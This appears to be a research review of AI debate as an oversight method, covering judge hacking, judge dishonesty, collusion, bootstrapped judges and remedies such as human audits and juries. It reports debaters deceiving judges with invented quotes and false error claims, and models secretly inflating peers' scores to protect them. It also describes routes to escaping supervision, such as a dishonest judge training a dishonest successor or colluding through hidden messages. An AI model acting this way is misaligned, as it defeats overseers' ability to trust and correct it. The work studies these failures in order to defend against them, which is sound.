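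They simulated training instead of updating any weights. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave each resulting debate a probability that the solution was correct. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew *n* solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. If a solution has rank *r* among *N*, counting from the worst, the probability of choosing it is

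(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The top solution of 50 is chosen 2% of the time when *n* is 1, 18% when it is 10 and 33% when it is 20. The researchers applied the same procedure to the critic, which keeps the critique that lowers the score most. This let them strengthen either side separately.

On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the judge more favourable and the solutions less accurate. Adding a critique reversed the fall in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped further on these problems and on ARC-AGI puzzles, but lowered accuracy on proofs in the language Lean, where letting the proposer think for longer was more useful.

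Strengthening the critic barely changed average accuracy in any of the three areas. A critic that was only told to find flaws did nearly as well as one selected for winning. According to a follow-up comment on the post, much of the benefit of extra critiques comes from averaging the judge's scores over several of them, and little comes from choosing the harshest.

Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from preliminary training runs. They consider it essential to train the critic, Bob, along with Alice, because freezing the critic's weights gave results no better than the single-player baseline.

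The amount of optimisation may explain the disagreement. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together still form one fixed source of reward, and Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source, however intelligent. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions may be too weak to find them. This method also can't carry a trick from one problem to the next, and Alice's impersonation of the judge seems to have spread that way.

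Arcadia Alignment acknowledges both limits and doesn't regard its result on critics as conclusive. It tested 28 problems, and its estimates become noisier as selection gets stricter. To support the method, it cites *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which found that the relation between a learned reward and a more reliable one was similar for best-of-*n* selection and reinforcement learning. That study had no opposing player, so the similarity may not extend to debate.

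The next table compares the three experiments.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among samples |
| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Code, puzzles, Lean proofs |
| Critic's text | At most 150 words in the main runs | Up to 768 tokens a turn | One to three paragraphs |
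| Accuracy of answers | Higher and more stable than without a critic | Higher than without a critic, for the weaker judge | Usually higher than without a critic |
| Main weakness | Depends on limiting the critic | Judge rejects correct answers | No lasting learning by either side |

### Are lies harder to defend?

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In these games, Alice defends something false when her solution is wrong, and Bob does so when he attacks a correct solution.

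For Alice, the evidence mostly supports the claim. She could easily defend false solutions when nobody objected, but a critic made this harder. Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong but convincing answers. At first she complied, and once wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training then overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as it did without the instruction. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than inventing a convincing mistake. But she also abandoned the instruction in the single-player version, so the judge alone was enough to discourage deliberate lying. In that version, she later learned other ways to fool the judge.

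Bob's results support the claim less well. The normal judge usually rejected his false objections when they were short, but his longer critiques overwhelmed it. His false objections worked on the weakened judge. When the researchers instructed him to mislead that judge, he claimed arithmetic errors that did not exist, and training did not correct him as it had corrected Alice. Lying remained a good strategy for him, even though Alice's accuracy improved.

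An example from Arcadia Alignment shows how a judge can reach the right verdict for a false reason. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network. In a simple case, a walker starts in the middle of a line of three points. The correct average is 5, since the walker needs one step to reach an end and four more on average to reach the other. The proposed formula gives 6, so it is wrong. One critic calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work in this case, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another calculated 4 and said this refuted the formula, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The case does refute the formula, but the critic persuaded the judge with an incorrect average.

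Winning by telling the truth was also hard. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers. When Bob was rewarded for classifying Alice's solutions himself, he learned to do it reasonably well. When his reward depended on leading the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob could recognise correct solutions, but the judge was either too inconsistent or too hard to persuade for him to learn how to convey what he knew. The 2018 claim concerns how hard it is to find a refutation, and this result suggests that getting a judge to act on one can also be hard.

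The judge may struggle partly because it has to decide whether Alice's final answer is right, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. So even when Bob identifies a real mistake, the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In the example with the unattainable limit, the judge agreed with Bob's objection early on, then spent most of a very long reply looking for the true minimum without finding it. Kenton and colleagues note that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

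The experiment covered only mathematics, where claims can be checked against a definite standard. A model judge may be much worse at telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on questions of value or taste. The judge and the debaters also had similar architectures and training data, so the results may not show how debaters would mislead a person or a very different model.

Using competition problems also limits how far the judge's approval rate can exceed true accuracy. As *More Convincing, Not More Correct* points out, this gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. At the baseline's peak accuracy of 72.6%, the limit is about 27 percentage points. On a task where the model is right one time in five, it would be 80 points.

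## Can a model judge be trusted to be honest, generation after generation?

In the experiments so far, model judges ruled wrongly because they were mistaken or because a debater persuaded them. A judge could also work out the right answer and report a different one. The debate theorems give payoffs only to the debaters, so they don't cover a judge's reasons for doing this. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which treats the human overseer as a player, describes the human in debate as a "passive judge". Treating the judge as passive is a reasonable simplification for an algorithm that checks prime numbers, but a language model may behave as if it preferred one outcome to another.

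### Mistakes, carelessness and misreporting

Suppose a model judge approves a contract with an unfair renewal clause. It may be mistaken about such clauses. It may have read the contract carelessly, and would have objected after a careful reading. Or it may recognise the clause as unfair and approve it anyway. The verdict is the same in all three cases, but a researcher can try to tell them apart by changing the conditions.

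| Cause of the wrong verdict | Nothing depends on the verdict | The judge has to check each clause | The judge favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Wrong | Usually still wrong | Wrong |
| Carelessness | Often wrong | Usually right | Often wrong |
| Misreporting | Right | Right, if nothing depends on it | Wrong |

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges change their verdicts when the prompt describes the consequences. Three open-weight models labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In some runs, the researchers added a sentence about what the scores would mean for the model that wrote the responses: retraining, permanent shutdown, or release to millions of users. The largest change came from a version of DeepSeek-R1, which called 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when told that high scores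 would lead to release.

Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter. But leniency helps the other model in all three conditions, so a judge that favoured that model would also be lenient. On average across all judges, conditions and types of response, however, unsafe labels fell by only 2.7 percentage points on one safety benchmark and by less than half a point on another. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences. This fits an unintended bias at least as well as a plan to mislead, so the study is weak evidence of dishonesty.

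Staged scenarios provide more direct evidence. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that leading models deliberately introduced errors into their answers to protect another model, although nobody had told them to protect it. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models inflated another model's scores when they thought nobody was watching, and pretended to grade it accurately when they thought people were. None of this happened in a debate, but a model judge also grades other models' work.

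### A judge with something to gain

A simple game shows what changes when the judge has a stake in the outcome. Alice writes a plan, Bob objects to it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The plan either is sound or has a flaw that benefits the judge, such as giving AI systems more access to a company's computers. The winning debater gets 1 and the loser gets −1. The judge gets 1 if it accepts a flawed plan and 0 otherwise.

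| Alice's plan | Verdict | Alice | Bob | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Accept | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sound | Reject | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Flawed | Reject | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Flawed | Accept | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The debaters' payoffs add up to zero in every row, as in an ordinary debate. With an honest judge, Alice does best by writing sound plans. A judge that pursues its own payoff accepts flawed plans. Bob can point out the flaw, but the judge already knows about it. If the judge also rejects sound plans, which doesn't lower its payoff, Alice wins only with flawed ones, so she learns in training to write them.

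Two debaters in a zero-sum game can't both gain by cooperating, but one of them could gain by cooperating with a judge that has a stake in the outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines collusion as coordination on an outcome that the agents prefer but that defeats the purpose of the protocol. Its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where some AI agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. If models sometimes cooperate at their own expense, zero-sum payoffs may not be enough to prevent the two debaters from colluding with each other.

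Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, analyse a related game with no opposing debater, in which a weak monitor sets the rewards of a stronger system. The right action is a number between 0 and 1, and the human's loss is the square of the error. If the strong system prefers actions that are 0.3 too high, the loss without supervision is 0.09. A monitor that prefers actions 0.1 too high, and can set any reward, steers the system to the monitor's preferred action, and the loss falls to 0.01. Because the monitor's bias replaces the system's, a monitor with a bias of 0.4 would instead raise the loss to 0.16.

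Bergemann and colleagues also show that the human can reduce the loss to zero by letting the monitor choose only from a fixed menu of reward schedules. Each schedule corrects for one bias, so by choosing a schedule the monitor in effect reports how biased the strong system is. If the report is false, the schedule sometimes leads the strong system to take an extreme action, and the monitor loses more from that action than it gains from the lie. The human only has to know an upper limit on the monitor's bias, but the monitor has to know the strong system's bias exactly and has to dislike extreme outcomes. The menu would not deter a judge from lying if it simply wanted the strong system to receive high rewards.

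### Assuming what debate is meant to provide

Developers would use debate because ordinary training may produce models that give false answers when nobody can check them. But the model judge comes from ordinary training too. A developer who could assume that the judge is honest would have as much reason to assume the same about the model in training, and then debate would be unnecessary. Training the judge through debate raises the same problem again, because that debate also needs a judge.

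*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, acknowledges that the judge may be misaligned. The main danger it describes is collusion, in which the judge chooses not to flag the other model's bad behaviour.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the judge needs much less trust than the debaters do. People need debate for answers they can't check, such as a plan thousands of pages long. The judge answers leaf questions, such as whether one clause renews a contract automatically. People can answer these themselves, so they can test the judge on the same kind of question it will face in training. The judge can also be an older model that developers have studied for years and that is too weak to plan a deception.

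A dishonest judge also has to lie consistently to do much damage. If the judge in the game above accepts half of the flawed plans and all of the sound ones, Alice earns an average of 0 for a flawed plan and 1 for a sound plan, so training still favours sound plans. In its strategy, Google DeepMind therefore recommends testing judges on real answers into which researchers have planted flaws. A judge that lets 5% of flaws through at random has a 95% chance of missing at least one in 59 such tests, although a miss alone wouldn't show whether the judge lied or made a mistake.

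These tests don't work if the judge can tell them from real debates. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater could pass on hidden information without losing. In the protocol for random oracles, a debater who believes that 75% of raters would say yes can state a figure slightly above or below 75% without the verifier noticing. These small deviations can carry a message, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues did not study collusion, but a judge that read the transcript could use such a message to recognise a real debate. A judge that sees only the leaf question would miss a message hidden in the rest of the transcript.

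The reply is therefore strongest when the judge answers only leaf questions, and weaker when the judge rules on a whole debate, as in most experiments. A weaker judge may be less able to deceive, but debaters can also mislead it more easily. When Kenton and colleagues restricted their judge's reasoning, Bob could sway it with invented quotations.

### Errors over five generations

Google DeepMind's strategy describes bootstrapping as a way to keep the judge trustworthy as models improve. Developers use the previous generation, already aligned, to judge the training of the next. Kenton and colleagues imitated one step of this process with a weaker Gemini model as the judge, but left scheming and deception for future work.

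Disagreement with people could build up over generations. Suppose each generation introduces new disagreement on 1% of leaf questions. If later generations inherit the earlier disagreements unchanged, the total after five generations is at most 5%. It could be lower because some changes may affect the same questions, and changing a yes-or-no answer twice restores the original.

Now suppose each generation also multiplies the disagreement it inherits by a factor *a*. If *e* is the new disagreement at each step, the total after *n* generations is

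*e*(*a*ⁿ − 1)/(*a* − 1).

| Generation | Inherited disagreement stays the same (upper limit) | Inherited disagreement doubles | Inherited disagreement halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 7% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 4% | 15% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 31% | 1.9% |

The outcome depends far more on what happens to old errors than on the 1% of new ones. *a* could be greater than 1 if a judge's errors shape what its successor learns. For example, a judge that accepts unfair renewal clauses rewards contracts that contain them, so the next model may treat such clauses as normal and start to accept similar ones about fees or cancellation. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that developers may reinforce an evaluator's blind spots if they revise it using outputs it previously selected. *a* could be less than 1 if people correct errors at each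 step, or if a more capable model recognises its predecessor's mistakes.

The factors in the table are illustrative. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists comparisons of review and control across successive systems as a research gap.

Comparing each judge only with its predecessor could hide a slow drift. If errors add up, each judge would differ from the last on only 1% of questions. If errors double, the drift would be easier to notice, because the fifth generation would differ from the fourth on at least 16% of questions. Comparing every generation with people would reveal either pattern, provided the sample included the questions that trained debaters choose.

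A dishonest judge can choose which 1% of questions to misreport, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to it. It might answer every routine question correctly and lie only about the changes that would let its successor escape supervision. It could also train its successor to be dishonest, so a single failure might be enough to end the chain of honest judges. If each generation independently has a 2% chance of turning out dishonest, the chance of at least one failure in five generations is about 10%.

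### When the judge falls behind

A developer could avoid the chain by keeping one old judge for all five generations. Its answers would not drift, and leaf questions would not necessarily get harder as the debaters improve. But the debaters would become much more capable than the judge.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how such a gap affects oversight. They had models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from evading oversight. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

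In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge that hadn't seen the source text chose between them. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three of the datasets, models with higher general ability were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at winning against the judge. They consider this promising because a model that specialises in judging might remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

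The estimated success rates are less encouraging. When the model under oversight is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, they are:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do best, but a judge that guesses is right half the time, so the judge's advantage over guessing is less than two percentage points. In the other games, a random player almost never wins.

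These estimates already allow for splitting the gap into smaller steps, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Whether smaller steps help depends on how much the game favours the overseer. The next figures apply their formula to an invented case in which the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, assuming that skill in the game rises point for point with general ability. If the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, one large step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%. Without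 that advantage, one large step succeeds 9% of the time, and four smaller steps all succeed less than 2% of the time.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each step separately, and that in practice errors at one step might make errors at the next more or less likely. They also assume that the debaters really oppose each other. Nobody trained these debaters against the judge, so the finding that stronger debaters gain no advantage may not hold after such training. More importantly for the judge's honesty, they assume that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has succeeded. Their calculation therefore shows how often a chain of honest overseers would succeed, but doesn't test whether the overseers are honest.

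### Where a safety case depends on the judge

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The safety case has four claims, and a dishonest judge would affect each differently.

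| Claim | Effect of a dishonest judge |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | The claim can still be true, but the debaters have learned to win false verdicts |
| Debaters who play this well give correct answers, except in a small share of cases | The claim can fail |
| Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use | The same judge rewards the same errors, so training doesn't remove them |
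| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | The limit may be right, but the agent may exceed it |

The claim about correct answers depends most directly on the judge. Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with a procedure, too long to run in practice, that follows every argument and counterargument to its end and has a simulated human judge decide each one. The debate must give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and the procedure's answers must be mostly true. The debate theorems support only the first requirement. The second depends on both human judgment and the model's simulation of it.

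The claim about tolerating errors uses the error rate from the earlier claims. Suppose sabotaging a research project would take at least 50 bad actions, and the agent takes 10,000 actions before the reset. At an error rate of 0.1%, the developers would expect 10 bad actions. If the judge had hidden errors and the true rate was 1%, they should expect 100. Buhl and colleagues add a final check in which several debates examine the finished paper, but a dishonest judge could approve a false paper in all of them.

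If the reward signal can mostly be trusted, Buhl and colleagues need evidence only that the debaters aren't deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn high rewards, not proof that they have no hidden aims. They say nobody yet knows how to obtain this evidence robustly. The judge could still have hidden aims, so they propose using tests of deception and strategic reasoning to show that it is incapable of scheming. This is plausible because the judge doesn't have to be superhuman.

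That argument works better for one old judge than for a chain of increasingly capable ones. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that arguments from inability depend on a system staying below some level of capability, and expects them to fail for sufficiently advanced systems. Once they fail, a developer needs positive evidence that the judge will not deceive even though it could. Google DeepMind's strategy has the same limit, since bootstrapping works only if the previous generation really was aligned.

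## What could restore part of the guarantee?

When a model answers the leaf questions, the theorems guarantee the result according to the model, M(*x*; J), instead of the result according to people, M(*x*; H). Word limits can slow judge hacking, but they don't correct the judge's errors. The most direct remedy for those errors is to have people answer the leaf questions.

### Keeping people for the leaf questions

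If people serve as the oracle, the original guarantee holds in full, and nobody has to trust a model judge to be honest. People can still make mistakes, but the main objection is the time it would take them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) measure a verifier's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits it must read, from the question and the debate transcript together, to decide every case correctly. The length of the transcript doesn't count, and the debaters may do unlimited work.

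A verifier provably needs to read only O(log *n*) bits to settle any problem that debate can settle efficiently, where *n* is the length of the question. In the proof, Alice writes out the check that the judge would have run on the transcript, Bob points to one step, and the verifier looks only at that step. If the check has *m* steps, the verifier reads log₂ *m* bits for Bob's pointer and three bits for the values at that step.

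For a question of one million bits, the paper puts the total at around 20 bits. This is also the minimum if the answer can depend on every bit of the question. A verifier that reads 20 bits can choose each one based on the previous ones, but there are only about 2²⁰, or roughly a million, places it could possibly read. Random choices would save at most three bits. The total can exceed 20 because it depends on the length of the check. A check with *n*² steps, which is a trillion here, needs 43 bits. Forty of these only specify where the verifier looks, and ordinary code can read them.

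These are bits in a formal computation, not questions about contracts or medical studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the count, and whether it stays as low when the debaters have limited computing power. Doubly-efficient debate partly answers this. If people's answers are fixed, each debate needs at most one of those answers, and the honest debater needs only polynomial time.

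Even one human answer per debate requires many answers over a training run. Wang's small experiments on judge hacking used 64 answers per step for up to 250 steps, or up to 16,000 verdicts. Liu and colleagues paid people $4.50 to judge a debate, which was expected to take 15 minutes, so the rate was $18 an hour. The table applies that rate to a hypothetical larger run of 1,000 steps with 1,000 debates each, a million debates in total, and assumes that a leaf question takes one minute.

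| What people do | Answers | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every debate and give a verdict | 1 million | 250,000 | $4.5 million |
| Answer one leaf question per debate | 1 million | 17,000 | $300,000 |
| Answer one leaf question in every hundredth debate | 10,000 | 170 | $3,000 |
| Estimate a probability in every debate, as the random-oracle theorem requires when *K* = 1 | 20 trillion | 330 billion | $6 trillion |

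So if people give fixed answers to short questions, a developer doesn't need to replace them with a model. Lawyers at $300 an hour would raise the second figure to $5 million, which a large AI company could still afford. Waiting for answers would also make the run about a week longer, if a thousand people work at once and each training step waits ten minutes for the slowest of them. But human raters aren't feasible if their answers vary and the debate needs precise probabilities.

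The evidence for this remedy is mostly theoretical. Liu et al. and Carro et al. had participants read whole debates, so their results don't show how accurately people answer isolated leaf questions. Brown-Cohen et al. also say it is an open question whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

### Correcting the judge with a sample of human answers

A developer can spend much less by letting a model answer every leaf question and asking people about a random sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this combination to estimate the average of human labels. Let J be the model's answer to a question and H the human answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let π be the probability that a person checks the question. In the simplest form of the method,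 the estimate for that question is J if nobody checks it and J + (H − J)/π if somebody does.

Suppose the judge approves a clause that people would reject, and π is 1%. In 99 cases out of 100 the estimate is 1, and in the remaining case it is −99, so it averages 0, the human answer. The average matches the human answer however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the developer chooses the questions at random with known probabilities.

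Gao and colleagues did not apply the method to training, but the same correction would make a debater's average payoff equal to the payoff under human answers. The theorems about prover-estimator debate concern average payoffs, so in principle they would again apply to M(*x*; H). But if the model and people disagree on 1% of questions, the rare corrections of 99 or 100 points would add noise to each reward with a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the difference between winning and losing. A developer would have to average over about 65,000 debates to reduce this noise to the size of a 1/256 margin.

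### Auditing the model judge

Human answers can also show whether a judge is accurate enough to use without correction. If a judge disagrees with people on a share *e* of questions, the chance of finding no disagreement in *N* random audits is (1 − *e*)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when *N* is about 3/*e*. A developer who finds no disagreement can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/*N*. An error rate of 1/256 can erase an honest prover's margin, and showing that the rate is below this takes about 768 audits with no disagreements.

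Each disagreement makes the requirement stricter:

| Disagreements found | Audits needed to show a rate below 1/256 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 768 |
| 1 | about 1,210 |
| 2 | about 1,610 |
| 5 | about 2,690 |

A judge that is good enough can still fail. If its true disagreement rate is 1 in 512, half the permitted rate, it has only about a 22% chance of passing 768 audits without a disagreement. To have a 90% chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 7,300.

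The table applies only if the developer fixes the number of audits in advance. A developer who keeps adding audits until the result looks good will sometimes approve a bad judge by luck. The intervals that Gao and colleagues construct stay valid no matter how often the developer checks the data. Their method also sends people more of the questions whose human answers are hard to predict. On comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average to within five percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. That precision is enough to compare two chatbots but far too coarse to measure an error rate of 0.4%.

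Some disagreements between the judge and the human auditor will be human mistakes. If a careful person gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, 768 audits will produce about eight disagreements even with a perfect judge. The majority answer of three people whose mistakes are unrelated would be wrong only 0.03% of the time, but this takes three times as many human answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct a judge's measured error rates for known human error rates. The correction assumes that, among questions with the same true answer, the model's errors are unrelated to the person's, so it fails if both share a misconception.

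*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of comparing a model with experts on a convenience sample, then relying on the model alone if they agree closely enough. Under its proposal, human ratings remain the quantity of interest. The model rates everything, and experts rate a planned subset whose size depends on how well the model's ratings predict theirs.

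### Which questions to audit

An audit can miss most of a judge's errors if it samples ordinary questions instead of the ones trained debaters reach. Suppose a judge is wrong about 0.1% of ordinary contract clauses, and trained debaters steer a fifth of their debates to clauses the judge gets wrong. An audit of 768 ordinary clauses would have a 46% chance of finding no errors, while an audit of 768 leaf questions from the trained debates would find about 154. A developer can easily collect these leaf questions by running the debaters and recording where their debates end.

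That sample goes out of date as training continues, even if the judge is frozen. To find when the two players in their debates, Alice and Bob, stopped improving, Kenton and colleagues matched each one against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Bob seemed to stop improving after roughly a quarter of training and Alice after about 40%. A developer could use the same test to decide when to run a new audit.

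Repeated audits need a higher level of confidence. If each of 20 audits has a 5% chance of approving a judge that is just over the limit, the chance of at least one such mistake is up to 64%. Keeping the overall chance below 5% takes about 1,530 questions per audit, or 31,000 in total. With three people per question and one minute per answer, the audits would cost about $28,000 at the rate Liu and colleagues paid. Human answers to every leaf question in the million debates would cost ten times as much.

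Even a well-chosen sample can miss errors that both debaters have learned to accept, such as the judge's false count in the debate about primes. Audits early in training are more likely to catch these errors, because the debaters still dispute them. A developer could also reward a separate model for finding leaf questions where people overrule the judge, but people would have to check each question it proposed.

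### Arguments that survive some errors

An audit limits the error rate but doesn't remove the errors. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes letting Bob overrule some of the judge's answers to make debate work despite them. Bob may rewrite the answers to any set of questions he chooses, up to a share ε of all questions. If the judge is wrong on no more than a share ε, and both debaters have unlimited computing power, Bob can correct every error that would have helped a false claim.

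This repairs the assumption that every leaf answer is right, but some true claims now lose. If all 1,000 clauses of a contract are fair and ε is 0.1%, Bob can declare one clause unfair, and Alice loses. But if eight of twelve studies support a drug and ε is 10%, Bob can reverse only one study, which still leaves a majority of seven.

These examples count only the questions within one debate. If ε is instead a share of all the questions people might face, Bob could reverse every one of the twelve studies, because they are such a tiny part of the total. A commenter on the post made a similar objection about an oracle that outputs whether a computer program ever stops. Bob could rewrite all the answers relevant to the program under debate, since they concern a tiny fraction of all programs.

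Bob also can't list all his questions, because there would be too many. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob before the debate and ask it about each question separately, resetting it every time. The verifier tries the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. The copy would need to have thought through a great many possible disputes in advance, which could be very hard, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid this.

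Developers would still need a value for ε. Irving suggests audits by teams of experts, or raising ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lowering it slightly. He admits that the second option "isn't amazing". It shows how cautious the system can be while still making progress, but not how often the judge is wrong, so it can't restore the proof. The post proposes a protocol but reports no experiments with it.

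### Checks that need no judgment

A program or an instrument can answer some leaf questions. A proof checker checks whether a step follows from the previous ones, a test shows whether code returns the right output, and a meter measures a reactor's energy output. If people accept the result as the answer, a model's disagreement with people no longer matters for that question. Flattery and emphatic language also have no effect on a proof checker. However, somebody has to express each claim in a form that the program can test, and make sure that the formal version means the same as the original.

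Even a reliable check may cover too little. The answer checker that Kenton and colleagues used did not test the reasoning behind an answer. Liu and colleagues note that an incomplete check can accept work that doesn't do what its users intended. For example, a sorting program might pass every test because it has memorised the expected outputs. An opposing debater could point this out, but the judge would still have to recognise it as a flaw.

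Checks are also easiest to find where model judges already do well. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models on deciding whether an answer was correct. The judges could see a reference answer, which makes the task easier than judging a debate. The best models were right 92% to 97% of the time in mathematics, where they mostly had to match a number or formula, but only 76% to 80% of the time on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

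In the review of research on caffeine, a program can confirm that a trial lasted six weeks and repeat the statistics, but it can't decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls work like this "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" and argues that such tasks are common in alignment research. It also warns that training tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

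Dishonest debaters can exploit a partial set of mechanical checks. Suppose code settles nine tenths of the possible leaf questions without error, and a model judge answers the rest with a 1% error rate. The error rate over all questions is 0.1%, but a dishonest debater can lead every debate to the remaining tenth, where the rate is at least ten times as high. Mechanical checks therefore fully restore the guarantee only for debates in which code can settle every leaf question.

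### Several judges

Voting can remove errors that judges don't share. If seven judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 87% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

Laddha and colleagues give a formula for the cases in between. It implies that *K* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ reduce the noise in a vote as much as

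*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli measured, this is about 2.2. For 32 judges it is 2.4, and no number of judges would bring it above 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a real panel of 32 models was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes on three tasks about what follows from a text.

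Combining small models into juries barely improved accuracy in the SLMJURY experiments. Laddha and colleagues tested all ten possible juries of three from the five best of their 16 judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference of about 39 verdicts in 65,000. All ten juries scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, which the researchers attribute to the top judges sharing most of their mistakes. A jury also takes three times as much computation as a single judge. Letting the judges criticise each other's verdicts made them slightly less accurate than their strongest member alone.

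Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven models that had read a debate. In some panels every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, and in others the judges had different personas and came from a pool of five models. The table shows how often each kind of panel, or its members after a discussion, reached the right answer.

| Judges | Method | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
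| Copies of one model | Majority vote | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Copies of one model | Vote weighted by confidence | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Copies of one model | Discussion, then individual answers | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Different models | Discussion, then individual answers | 63.1% | 64.3% |

None of the differences between three and seven judges was statistically significant. The panels in the second row scored 63.1% before reading the debate and 62.1% after, so the debate did not improve their accuracy. Forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

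Discussion helped the panels of seven different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In these panels, judges who were in the minority and wrong switched to the right answer 27.8% of the time, while those who were in the minority and right gave it up 11.1% of the time. Among seven copies of one model, minority judges who were right switched more often (16.5%) than those who were wrong (8.6%). Because the diverse panels differed in both models and personas, we can't tell which of the two helped. The experiment also didn't include voting in diverse panels, where it has the best chance of working.

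The planted beliefs also limit what we can learn from these scores about panel size. Half of the panels had a majority with a false belief, so if each judge voted for its own belief, panels of any size would be right half the time.

The accuracy of people's votes rose from 43.1% to 62.5% after a debate, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when weighted by confidence. But individual verdicts in the same two experiments were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so most of the improvement came from reading the debate, not from voting. Discussion among people did not improve accuracy further.

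Choosing a panel's members well may matter more than adding new ones. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. This raised one measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed were among the six most accurate but shared many errors with the other members. Their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy. To make such swaps, a developer has to know which models err on the same questions, and could learn this from the human answers in an audit. Debaters trained against the new panel will still look for errors its members share, so the panel needs audits of its own.
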